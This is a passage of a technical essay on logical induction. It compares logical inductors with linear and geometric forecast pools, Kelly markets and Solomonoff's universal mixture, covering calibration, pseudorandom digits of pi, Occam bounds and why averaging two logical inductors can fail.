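The 60-cent trader's implied probability moves too, but only because the trader orders like a fractional Kelly bettor who believes 60%, which puts the implied probability between 60% and the price. The half-share trader's orders could likewise come from a very cautious bettor who is certain that the sentence is true and stakes 17.5% of the Kelly amount at 35 cents and 25% at 50 cents. They could also come from a full Kelly bettor whose probability changes whenever the price moves. The trader's program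 contains neither of these beliefs, and a pool would give very different results depending on which one we used.

The idea extends from one bet to a series of bets. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) summarises a result from the French mathematician Jean Ville's 1939 thesis: for every event of probability zero, there is a betting strategy whose wealth grows to infinity if the event happens. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) states that anyone who tests a distribution with a betting strategy implicitly specifies an alternative distribution, and that a strategy starting with $1 ends with capital equal to the alternative's probability for what happened divided by the original's.

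The strategy has to specify a bet after every possible result, though. Suppose one team of scientists bets on an experiment, and a second team sees the result and then decides to bet on another. Each bet implies an alternative for its own experiment, but nobody has specified how the second team would have bet if the first result had been different, so the two bets don't imply a single distribution over both experiments.

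Some strategies bet on only part of what happens. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before, while nothing is known about the odd bits. Kusum builds a complete forecaster that uses this rule for the even bits and copies the main predictor's probabilities for the odd ones. The main predictor's total log loss can then exceed the completed forecaster's by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the program that describes the rule. The Kelly market has the same kind of bound. But the completed forecaster takes half its probabilities from the predictor, so it couldn't have been included in a pool beforehand.

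*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) leaves the gaps unfilled instead. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Gamblers bet on behalf of these models in a market, and the market's prices are the forecast.

These constructions all rely on coherent market prices and fail for exactly the trades that remove contradictions. Suppose A and its negation cost 40 cents each, and a trader with $1 buys one share of each. The trader then has $1.20 in every plausible world. Multiplying this wealth by the prices gives probabilities of 48% for A and 48% for its negation, which add up to 96%. The method requires every payoff to have a single price, but here a guaranteed dollar costs a dollar in cash and 80 cents as a pair of shares.

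If the trader spent its whole dollar on pairs, the figures would add up to 100%, with 50% for each claim. These are just the market's own prices rescaled. If A had cost 20 cents and its negation 60, the same trade would have implied 25% and 75%. A forecaster who gives A a 10% chance and one who gives it a 90% chance would both be glad to buy the pair, so we can't tell from the purchase which of them the trader agrees with.

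### More than one price that works

The traders in LIA don't always determine a single price, whereas a pool gives a single answer for given inputs and weights. If the arbitrage trader is the only trader, it won't trade as long as A and "not not A" have the same price, whether that is 5 cents or 95.

Even a single sentence can have several fixed points. Suppose a trader orders m − 0.5 shares when the price is m, so it buys above 50 cents and sells below it. If nobody else trades the sentence, then $0, 50 cents and $1 are all fixed points, because the trader sells at $0, orders nothing at 50 cents and buys at $1.

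The price LIA posts then depends on the order in which MarketMaker searches the possible prices. If this trader is first on the list, its weighted gain is at most about 3 cents at any price, so the tolerance allows every price from zero to $1 until day 5. Two implementations of LIA with the same traders in the same order could post opposite prices if one began its search at zero and the other at $1, and neither price would reflect any information about the sentence. The effect wears off if the price stays at an extreme, because a trader that keeps selling at zero or buying at $1 has money at risk, and Budgeter eventually stops its copies.

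Other traders can remove the extra fixed points. If the 60-cent trader is first on the list and the crowd-follower is second, the orders balance only at 70 cents, where the 60-cent trader sells a tenth of a share and the crowd-follower, which has half the weight, buys a fifth. That price is above both 60 and 50 cents, the prices at which the two traders stop trading. Writing it as a weighted average of 60% and 50% requires weights of 2 and −1, and a pool doesn't allow negative weights.

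If the two traders swap places, their orders balance at 40 cents, below both stopping points, and zero and $1 are fixed points again.

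## Predicting distant digits of pi

The Ackermann function, Ack, grows very fast. Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, which is far too large to write out in decimal. Garrabrant and colleagues use the function to build claims that are easy to state but very hard to check. The nth claim is that the Ack(n,n)th decimal digit of π is a 7.

The obvious price for a distant claim is 10 cents, which assumes that 7 appears at a tenth of these positions and that no fast program can predict which ones. This is plausible but unproven. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that, as far as they know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit of π better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

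### Three experts who are all too high

Suppose three experts assign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to each of these claims. A linear pool can't go below 20%, and it reaches 20% only if the third expert gets all the weight. For a yes-or-no claim, a geometric pool averages the experts' log-odds, so it also stays between 20% and 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 33% and the geometric pool gives 32%.

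The price in a Kelly market of these three is their wealth-weighted average, so it has the same limits. Bets on the fifth claim would stay open longer than anyone could wait, so no money would move and the price would stay at 33 cents. Even if the digits were revealed promptly, the third expert would end up with all the money and the price would settle at 20 cents. From then on, the price's log loss would exceed that of a 10% forecast by an average of 0.037 per claim.

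### A trader that waits for its bets to settle

The delay is a problem for logical induction's traders too. Suppose the price is always 33 cents, and a trader sells one share of each new claim. It should make about 23 cents a share on average. But until the deductive process settles the claims, there are plausible worlds in which all of these digits are 7s, and in those worlds the trader owes a dollar on every share. After 1,000 days it could be $670 down. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market.

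LIA's prices can even move in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose the first three traders on its list order 0.5 − m, 0.3 − m and 0.2 − m shares of each claim at a price of m, starting with the fifth claim. With exact fixed points and nobody else trading, the price is 40 cents. The third trader sells a fifth of a share each time, so it loses 12 cents per claim in the worlds where every open claim is true. Budgeter therefore stops the copy of this trader with a $1 budget on the ninth trade, before any claim has settled, and the price rises to 41.5 cents. The sellers run out of budget first because selling an unlikely claim puts more money at risk than buying it.

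The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof avoids this by limiting its open positions. They describe the case where the price is too low, but the same method works when it is too high. Suppose the price of the nth claim on day n is above 13 cents on infinitely many days. The trader starts selling at 11.5 cents and sells its full allowance at 13 cents or more. The allowance is one share, minus the shares it has sold on claims that are still open.

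To find out which claims are open, the trader checks whether the sentences released so far settle them. These checks can be slow, and the trader has to run in polynomial time, so on day n it spends at most n steps on each one. It treats a claim as open until a check finishes, which may be long after the claim has settled but always happens eventually.

The total number of shares sold grows without limit. If it didn't, the trader's old positions would all eventually close, its allowance would return to nearly a full share, and it would sell most of a share the next time the price passed 13 cents.

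Each share brings in at least 11.5 cents. Because the digits are unpredictable, the fraction of 7s among the claims sold approaches 10%, so from some day on it stays below 10.75%. The trader therefore keeps at least 0.75 cents per share sold, before allowing for open positions, which can cost it at most a dollar. From that day on, in every plausible world,

net worth ≥ $0.0075 × (shares sold) − $1

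The trader's gains grow without limit while its losses are bounded, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep returning to 13 cents, or to any other price clearly above 10. A trader that buys instead of selling rules out prices that keep falling clearly below 10 cents, so the price of the nth claim on day n must converge to 10 cents.

This trader has 10% written into its program, but LIA doesn't need to be given the right figure, because its list includes a version of the trader for every fraction and every margin. A version with 5% written in would lose money whenever it sold below 10 cents, and Budgeter would stop its copies one by one.

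### The conditions

The general theorem, learning pseudorandom frequencies, applies to a sequence of claims if a program can write out the claims in polynomial time, the deductive process eventually proves or disproves each one, and the sequence is pseudorandom with some frequency p. The last condition means that the fraction of true claims approaches p in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time rule can select. The price of the nth claim on day n then converges to p.

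These selection rules may use the market's prices, as long as they vary continuously with them. The proof needs rules that can depend on prices because the trader sells only on days when the price is high. If the price were high exactly when the digit was a 7, every claim the trader sold would be true, and it would lose money on every sale.

When every claim in the sequence is a theorem, the frequency is 1 in any selection, so the pseudorandomness condition holds automatically. This special case is called provability induction. If a polynomial-time program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth on day n converges to $1, however long the proofs are. If it generates refutable sentences, the price converges to $0. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the nth claim could be that its output for input n is one of these three. Running the program proves each claim,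 but there may be no single proof that covers every input. The prices still approach $1 long before anyone could finish the runs.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without rigorous proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. Once Hardy had verified enough, he could reasonably trust the next result before he had a proof.

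The pace of one claim a day is arbitrary. A program that generates the theorems in polynomial time can generate the (n²)th on day n, so that theorem's price on day n also converges to $1. Provability induction doesn't help with the claims about 7s, because only some of them are true and, on the assumption above, no efficient program can pick out the true ones.

### Calibration and the clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two calibration theorems for sequences of claims that a program can generate in polynomial time and that the deductive process eventually settles. The first, recurring calibration, covers the claims whose price on their day falls in a given range, say 75 to 85 cents. If there are infinitely many such claims and the fraction that are true converges, the limit is between 75% and 85%. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely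 often.

Calibration alone is easy to fake. If too few of a forecaster's 80% claims are true, it can repair its record by also assigning 80% to claims that are certain. The second theorem, recurring unbiasedness, therefore covers every selection of claims that the pseudorandomness condition covers, not just selections by price. It concerns the average gap between price and truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If this average converges, it converges to zero. Otherwise, it still comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

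Something that happens infinitely often can still be rare, as an example called "clusters" shows. The claims come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every claim in the kth batch states that the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even, so the claims in a batch are all true or all false. Each batch makes up at least 90% of the claims up to its end, so the share of true claims is at least 90% after a true batch and at most 10% after a false one.

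If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is the right probability for each claim. But by the end of the tenth batch, a forecaster who says 50% has assigned it to more than a billion claims, at least 90% of which turned out the same way. The observed frequency of true claims keeps swinging forever, and the forecaster looks calibrated only when that frequency passes through 50%.

A logical inductor's prices for these claims converge to 50 cents. The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies doesn't cover this case, because the fraction of true claims never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version that uses only "patient" selections, which include only a limited number of claims between each day n and some much later day. If half the claims in every such selection are true in the long run, the price converges to 50 cents. The trader that sold the 7s picks its claims in a similar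 way, since it never has more than one open share.

A further theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, drops the qualifier "infinitely often" for selections sparse enough that a polynomial-time program can settle each selected claim before the next comes up. For these selections, the average gap between price and truth converges to zero. For example, if the nth claim takes 2ⁿ steps to check, a selection could include claims 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536.

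Long stretches of apparent miscalibration also occur outside logical induction. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied forecasting when answers can arrive arbitrarily late, and found that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero. In the clusters, for example, always saying 90% would give an average log loss of at most 0.33 per claim at the end of any true batch, against 0.69 for always saying 50%. The Kelly market's regret bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that each bet pays out before the next one.

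### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Linear pools have a calibration problem even when the answers arrive immediately. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless one forecast has all the weight.

Suppose an event happens half the time. Two forecasters each read a different instrument that is right 80% of the time, and the instruments err independently. Each forecaster gives a calibrated probability of 80% or 20%. But when both say 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, because two agreeing readings are stronger evidence than one.

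| Forecasts | Share of cases | Event happens | Pool with equal weights | Pool after beta curve | Pool with squared odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 94.1% | 80% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| One of each | 32% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 5.9% | 20% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The linear and geometric pools give the same figures here, and both are too cautious. The last two columns show corrections described below.

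A short calculation shows why the linear pool always has this problem. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with Y equals its own variance. Now let q be the pool of two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂, with weights w and 1 − w. Then

Cov(q, Y) = w Var(p₁) + (1 − w) Var(p₂)

Var(q) = w Var(p₁) + (1 − w) Var(p₂) − w(1 − w) Var(p₁ − p₂)

The pool's variance equals its covariance with Y only if the gap between the forecasts is constant. Calibrated forecasts have the same average, so a constant gap must be zero, which makes the forecasts identical. If the forecasts differ, the pool varies less than a calibrated forecast with the same covariance would. In the example, the pool's variance is 0.061 and its covariance with Y is 0.09.

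*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where the pooled distribution is too wide. In an example with three equally good forecasters from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pool's variance averages 4.17, but the average squared error of its mean is only 2.83. Looking for forecasters who disagree can make this worse. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, diversity may help when averaging single-number forecasts but harm a pool of probabilities.

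Linear pools nevertheless do well in many applications. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that individual forecasts are often overconfident, so widening the distribution tends to help. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 argument that most applications still focus on the linear pool.

A pool can also be corrected. Ranjan and Gneiting put the pooled probability through an S-shaped curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, and fit its two parameters to past forecasts. They illustrated this on forecasts of rain. The column in the table sets both parameters to 3. Another method, extremising, raises the geometric mean of the experts' odds to a power a, also fitted to data. The table uses a = 2. *Aggregating forecasts* describes tests by the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues in which extremising beat the plain average, the median,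 the geometric pool and the beta-transformed pool on real forecasts, even though the data didn't match the method's statistical assumptions.

If prices behaved like the uncorrected pool, and claims like those in the example kept coming and settled promptly, a trader could buy whenever the price was near 80 cents and make about 14 cents a share on average. Under the logical induction criterion, the market must therefore eventually correct its prices, without anyone choosing a curve to fit.

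Someone who prefers pools could say that the same repairs solve the problem of the 7s. Raising the three experts' average odds to a power of about 2.95 gives 10%. Alternatively, a fourth expert who always says 10% could join, and the pool could move its weight to that expert. LIA would take far longer to reach 10% than a statistician, who could make either repair in an afternoon by computing a million digits of π, seeing that about a tenth are 7s, and assuming that the distant digits are similar.

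This is a reasonable reply, because a pool and a logical inductor do different jobs. A pool combines today's probabilities into one and has no rule for learning from what happens next. A logical inductor is an infinite sequence of prices, and the theorems describe that whole sequence. A pool with a procedure for updating its weights or refitting its curve would be a closer comparison. On any particular day, even the uncorrected pool may forecast much better than the inductor. For example, the three experts' pool gives the fifth claim 33%, but LIA will price it at zero if none of the traders active on day 5 trades it.

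### How long the guarantees take

All the theorems in this section describe what happens in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on how long convergence takes. If the trader sells a full share of the fifth claim on day 5, it can't sell again until that claim settles, which probably takes at least about Ack(5,5) days. It then sells a share of the current claim and has to wait far longer for that one to settle.

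LIA can allow many such sales. If the trader is 20th on the list and never falls as much as $5 behind, its winnings are limited to about $100 million. At 3 cents a share, it would take more than three billion shares to reach that limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader could profit faster.

No program can compute, for each theorem, the deadlines by which a logical inductor's price must come within given distances of $1. If one could, we could use it to decide which sentences are provable. For any sentence, we would search at once for a proof and for a missed deadline. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below $1.

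The running time is also enormous. Suppose MarketMaker prices ten sentences by trying every combination of prices in steps of 1/1,024 of a dollar. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, and it would check each against 1,024 combinations of "true" and "false". It might stop early, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't give a figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They leave open how much faster the prices could converge if the algorithm spent more time on each day.

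Learning the odds on digits of π doesn't always take this much computation. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward before its next choice. In their example, one option in round t pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a fixed amount. Hypotheses bid for control in an auction, where each bid is a promised reward and can't exceed the bidder's wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent learns to choose the digit when the fixed amount is below 1/2 and the fixed amount when it is above 1/2.

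This agent can run in only slightly more time than the limit on the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such agent can run within that limit. Its guarantees are also only asymptotic, so it may bet at poor odds early on. It doesn't assign a price to every sentence, and whether a stricter version could match a logical inductor's coherence is an open question.

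## Mixing every computable predictor

The pools that overpriced the 7s had only three experts, and all three gave estimates that were too high. A pool with more members is more likely to include a good one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed pooling every predictor a computer can run, as an ideal method for predicting a sequence of observations. His pool is linear, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat it as the method most similar to their algorithm.

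### Solomonoff's mixture

We write the observations as a sequence of bits. A predictor gives, for every finite string, the probability that the sequence starts with that string. A predictor that models the bits as fair coin flips gives 011 a probability of 1/8, and one that assigns probability 1 to the all-zeros sequence gives it 0.

Infinitely many members can't have equal weights that sum to 1, so Solomonoff's mixture weights them by simplicity. If the shortest program for a predictor is K bits long, the predictor gets a weight of 2^(−K), which is about 1/1000 for a 10-bit program. These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another, a rule that the programming language can enforce. The mixture gives a string x the probability

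ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

where the sum runs over all predictors ν. A different programming language would change each weight by at most a fixed factor.

No program can list all the computable predictors and nothing else, because no program can tell in general whether another program will ever return an answer. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) describes how Leonid Levin got around this by widening the class to the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, some of which are defective predictors. A semimeasure may give 0110 and 0111 probabilities that add up to less than its probability for 011, as if the sequence might stop there. "Lower-semicomputable" means that a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards the right value, without showing how close they are. A program can list all of these semimeasures, and the mixture of them, known as the universal semimeasure, is itself one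 of them.

If a general-purpose computer runs random coin flips as its program, the probability that its output starts with x matches the probability the mixture assigns to x, up to a constant factor.

### A floor under every outcome

Every term in the mixture's sum is zero or positive, so dropping all but one can only lower the total:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

The mixture therefore gives each string at least any member's weight times the probability that member assigns to the string, a property called domination. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) defines a lower-semicomputable semimeasure as universal if it dominates all the others.

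In terms of log loss, domination is the Kelly market's regret bound with infinitely many bettors. Measured in bits, where a 50% forecast has a loss of one bit, a pool's total loss exceeds a member's by at most log₂(1/weight). For a member with a weight of 1/1000, that is about 10 bits over all time.

Suppose such a member has 0.1% of the weight and is certain that the sequence goes 010101 and so on forever. The other 99.9% is on fair coin flips, and the pattern turns out to be right.

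| Bits seen | Weight on the pattern | Pool's probability for the correct next bit | Pool's total loss | Coin predictor's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 51.6% | 4.96 | 5 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 75.3% | 8.98 | 10 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 9.96 | 20 |

The pool's loss never reaches 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

Pooling also does much better than trusting one hypothesis at a time. Hutter compares the two for hypotheses that make definite predictions. If the correct hypothesis is thousandth on a list, a predictor that always uses the first hypothesis that still fits the data can make 999 mistakes before reaching it. A weighted vote in which the correct hypothesis has a weight of 1/1000 makes at most nine mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

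For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π, the mixture's total loss on the whole infinite expansion is at most 1,000 bits, plus a constant. So it gives nearly every digit a probability close to 100% once it has seen the digits before it, whereas a logical inductor gives each possible value of a distant digit a probability of 10%. They differ because the mixture has unlimited time to compute.

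Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, proves that no computable predictor can dominate all other computable predictors. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the next bit that it considers less likely. The predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most about 2^(−n). But the sequence is computable, so another computable predictor gives it probability 1, and the gap between their log losses grows by at least about one bit with every step.

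### Why a geometric pool has no floor

A geometric pool with fixed weights can fall further and further behind its best member, as the exponential bettors' price did.

One member can also pull a geometric pool down on a single forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of two equally weighted forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which pool to about 3% geometrically and about 25% linearly.

A geometric pool fails when its members include every computable predictor, because any member can veto an outcome by giving it probability zero. Some member is certain that the first bit is 0 and another that it is 1, so both possibilities get zero. The same happens to every longer string. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) states the general condition that a geometric pool is a proper distribution only if the product of the members' opinions can be rescaled to total 1.

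Excluding members that ever assign a probability of 0 wouldn't be enough. Suppose members with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on assign heads the probabilities 2^(−4), 2^(−16), 2^(−64) and so on. Raised to the power of their weights, these become 2^(−2), 2^(−4), 2^(−8) and so on, and their infinite product is zero. If we give half the total weight to members like these and the other half to members that assign the same probabilities to tails, both outcomes again get zero, although every member gives both a positive probability.

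The veto is useful when it is based on evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which experts look for a monster under three beds. Suppose one expert finds nothing under the first bed and another finds nothing under the second. Each gives the bed they checked 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, while the geometric pool gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible. But in a list of all programs, most of the zeros come from programs that have no evidence for them.

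### Floors under the prices of a logical inductor

Most traders in a logical inductor don't state probabilities, so we can't get a lower bound by dropping terms from a sum. Garrabrant and colleagues instead get one from traders who buy whatever is underpriced.

Suppose the axioms can't disprove a sentence. A trader buys one share of it when the price is below 50 cents, another when the price is below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, with at most one new share a day. (Its orders have to vary continuously with the price, so it phases in each purchase.) It never spends more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would keep accumulating shares, and on every day some plausible world would make each of them worth $1. Its possible gains would have no limit, so it would exploit the market. The price of a sentence that can't be disproved therefore converges to something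 above zero. By the same argument with selling, the price of a sentence that can't be proved converges to something below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

If this trader is tenth on LIA's list, its gains stay below $6,144, so it can't accumulate more than 6,144 shares. The price therefore can't settle below about 2^(−6,145), which is positive but too small to be useful.

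Another family of traders gives a better floor, and it covers all sentences at once. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given sentence. Trader number k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence priced below 2^(−κ)/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ) dollars on each sentence and at most one dollar in total. No program can compute κ exactly, so the trader uses lower bounds on 2^(−κ), which rise to the true value as it runs programs for longer.

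Now suppose that, for every k, some sentence that can't be disproved settles at less than half of trader k's threshold. Trader k then ends up with k + 1 shares of it and could be at least $k ahead. We can combine the family by adding trader 2 at half size, trader 8 at a quarter, trader 24 at an eighth and so on. The possible gains of these pieces are at least $1, $2, $3 and so on, while all their losses together stay within a dollar. The combined trader would exploit the market, so for some k there is no such sentence. With C = 1/(2k + 2) for that k, every sentence that can't be disproved has

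limiting price ≥ C × 2^(−κ)

This result and the matching ceiling of 1 − C × 2^(−κ) for sentences that can't be proved are called the Occam bounds. They are named after Occam's razor because simpler sentences get higher floors. A linear pool would have the same floor if it included, for each sentence that can't be disproved, a member with weight C × 2^(−κ) who was certain of that sentence. But none of the traders is certain of anything, and the same trader would buy both a claim and its negation if both fell below their thresholds.

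Some theories, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, need infinitely many axioms. A positive lower bound on the probability of each axiom does not guarantee a positive probability that all of them are true. For example, if a reasoner with no prior information about sets gave each new axiom an independent 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a set of sentences, and they are consistent with each other and with the axioms, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all of them being true together, a property they call uniform non-dogmatism. Their trader k buys up to k + 1 shares in total, each for less than 1/(k + 1) dollars. These shares could all pay off in the same world, because the sentences can all be true at once.

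### Beating the mixture

To compare a logical inductor with Solomonoff's mixture, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language. These symbols do not appear in the axioms and stand for the bits of an unknown sequence. The price of "b₁ is false, b₂ is true and b₃ is true" serves as the probability that the sequence starts with 011.

*Logical Induction* proves that the limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure. This means that for some positive constant C, the limiting price of every string is at least C times its probability under the universal semimeasure. The proof again uses a trader who spends at most a dollar, this time on strings whose prices are far below those probabilities. If no such C existed, the expected payoff of these purchases under the universal semimeasure could be made as large as we like. At least one sequence must pay the average or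 more, and since the axioms don't rule out any sequence, a world with that payoff is always plausible.

Together, the two lower bounds imply that the total loss of the limiting prices exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most K + log₂(1/C) bits, where K is the length of the predictor's program. In this respect, the limiting prices behave like a linear pool of all computable predictors.

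The domination is strict, so the mixture has no such floor relative to the limiting prices. The proof considers bit sequences that sort programs by their output. Bit i must be 0 if program i halts and outputs 0, must be 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and can be either otherwise. A computer can list these rules by running all the programs and noting each result as it comes in, so by uniform non-dogmatism the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences that obey every rule.

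No computer can produce such a sequence, though. If one could, we could write a program that looks up its own bit and outputs the opposite. The mixture therefore gives the obedient sequences a total probability of zero. Suppose it gave them 10%. For some length, the opening strings that break no rule would have a total probability of at most 12%, and we could write those strings into a program. To choose any later bit, the program would raise its lower bounds on the mixture's probabilities until they totaled at least 8% on continuations of these strings. It would then pick a bit that had at least half of this probability, or 4%. If that bit broke a rule, at most 12% − 4% = 8% would be left for the obedient sequences, which contradicts the 10%. The program would therefore always pick correctly, which is impossible.

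This argument depends on lower bounds that only rise. It doesn't apply to the limiting prices of a logical inductor, because a market's prices can also fall.

The result also matters for logic. Solomonoff's mixture could be turned into a logical reasoner by numbering all sentences, treating their truth values as the bits, and conditioning on more axioms of arithmetic each day. But the mixture's probability that all the axioms hold is zero, so the reasoner would divide by probabilities that approach zero, and its conditional probabilities may behave badly. A logical inductor's limiting prices give the axioms a positive joint probability.

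LIA's limiting prices are not the best possible predictor, however. Hutter proves that no distribution that a program can approach in the limit dominates all the others of that kind. LIA's limiting prices are such a distribution, so there is another that they do not dominate.

### The limit and the days before it

These floors concern the limiting prices. Cromwell's rule says that only logical truths and falsehoods should get a probability of 1 or 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Solomonoff's mixture obeys the rule for every string at all times. LIA breaks it every day, because it gives a price of zero to any sentence that no active trader trades. A Bayesian who started at zero could never recover, but LIA computes new prices from new orders each day, so a mistaken zero can disappear as soon as a trader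 notices it.

The limiting prices would not make a good market. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, an online post, describes a trader that exploits a coherent market whose prices are the same every day. There are 2^m strings of m bits, and their prices add up to a dollar, so at least one of them costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. Each day, the trader sells whatever it holds and spends a dollar on the next string on a list of all finite strings. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never risks more than that dollar. When it reaches the cheapest string of 20 bits, its dollar buys at least a million shares, each of which might pay a dollar. The trader exploits the market because its possible gains grow without limit as the strings get longer.

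The same trader would exploit any pool of coherent experts whose probabilities and weights never change. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* takes this as a sign that the logical induction criterion may be too strict, since it rules out the prices that a logical inductor converges to. The post suggests either ignoring gains that occur only in a set of worlds with zero probability, or counting a trader as exploiting the market only if its wealth tends to infinity. The second rule would exclude this trader, which is usually a dollar down and only occasionally has large gains. A comment below the post sketches another trader that would exploit constant prices even under the second rule. It spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth in a series of ever longer conjunctions, where the nth is priced at 2^(−n) or less, and keeps them all.

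## Averaging two logical inductors

Many price sequences meet the logical induction criterion, so someone with two logical inductors over the same deductive process might want to average them. A linear pool seems safe because it preserves any coherence its inputs share. For example, if both inductors' prices for a series of theorems tend to $1, so does the average price.

The researcher Sam Eisenstat asked whether every weighted average of two logical inductors, with rational weights, is itself a logical inductor. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, showed that the answer is no in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.)

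### Sentences about today's price

The first inductor can be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. For each day n, Garrabrant takes the sentence

Sₙ: "the first inductor's price for Sₙ on day n is below 50 cents"

Kurt Gödel's diagonal lemma allows a sentence of arithmetic to refer to itself in this way. A program can write Sₙ down quickly. We can find out whether Sₙ is true by running the first inductor's program up to day n and looking at the price, which takes some number of steps f(n).

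The first inductor's price for Sₙ on day n tends to 50 cents. Suppose it kept returning to 40 cents or less. Sₙ would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the deductive process to prove the sentence, and then buy again at the next opportunity. It would make more than 50 cents each time and never have more than one share at risk. If the price kept returning to 60 cents or more, a seller would profit in the same way, and both arguments work for any margin around 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for every threshold strictly between zero and $1, and call the result paradox resistance. They compare it to a friend with a brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow." Being confident that the claim is true would make it false, and being confident that it is false would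 make it true, so your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

In the same way, for all large enough n, the price of Sₙ is slightly above or below 50 cents. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so they can't depend on which side of 50 cents it falls. The unbiasedness theorem also implies that the fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, so infinitely many of the sentences are true and infinitely many are false.

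A trader could get around this by running the first inductor's program to get the exact price before placing its order. The order could then be a number that doesn't vary with the price. Running the program takes f(n) steps, which must be more than any polynomial-time trader can take, since otherwise the trader would exploit the inductor. So no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time.

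### An inductor for stronger traders

Garrabrant builds the second inductor like LIA, except that its traders may take time polynomial in f(n) instead of n. Because f is computable, TradingFirm can run the first inductor, count its steps, and set each program's time limit from that count. The rest of the construction and its proof are unchanged, so none of these traders exploits the second inductor's prices.

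The second inductor is also a logical inductor in the ordinary sense. Running the first inductor for n days takes f(n) steps, which is at least n, so any trader that runs in time polynomial in n also runs in time polynomial in f(n). The longer list of traders therefore includes every ordinary efficient trader, and none of them exploits the second inductor's prices.

The second inductor's price for Sₙ on day n tends to $1 when Sₙ is true and to $0 when it is false. A trader on the longer list has time to run the first inductor's program and check whether Sₙ is true. If true sentences kept selling for 95 cents or less, the trader could buy them one at a time and make at least 5 cents on each, forever. This creates no paradox because Sₙ is about the first inductor's price, which trades in the second market don't affect.

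In *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, Garrabrant shows that an ordinary logical inductor also withstands slower traders if we keep only its prices on days that are far enough apart. For example, its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day is 2^(2ⁿ), form an inductor against exponential-time traders, relative to the theorems released by those days. If an exponential-time trader exploited these prices, it would need at most about 2^(nᶜ) steps to compute its nth order, for some constant c. That is eventually less than 2^(2ⁿ), so a polynomial-time trader could place the same orders on those days, do nothing on the others, and exploit the original inductor. The converse fails because the kept prices can form an exponential-time inductor even if the prices on the skipped days never converge.

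### The average reveals the answer

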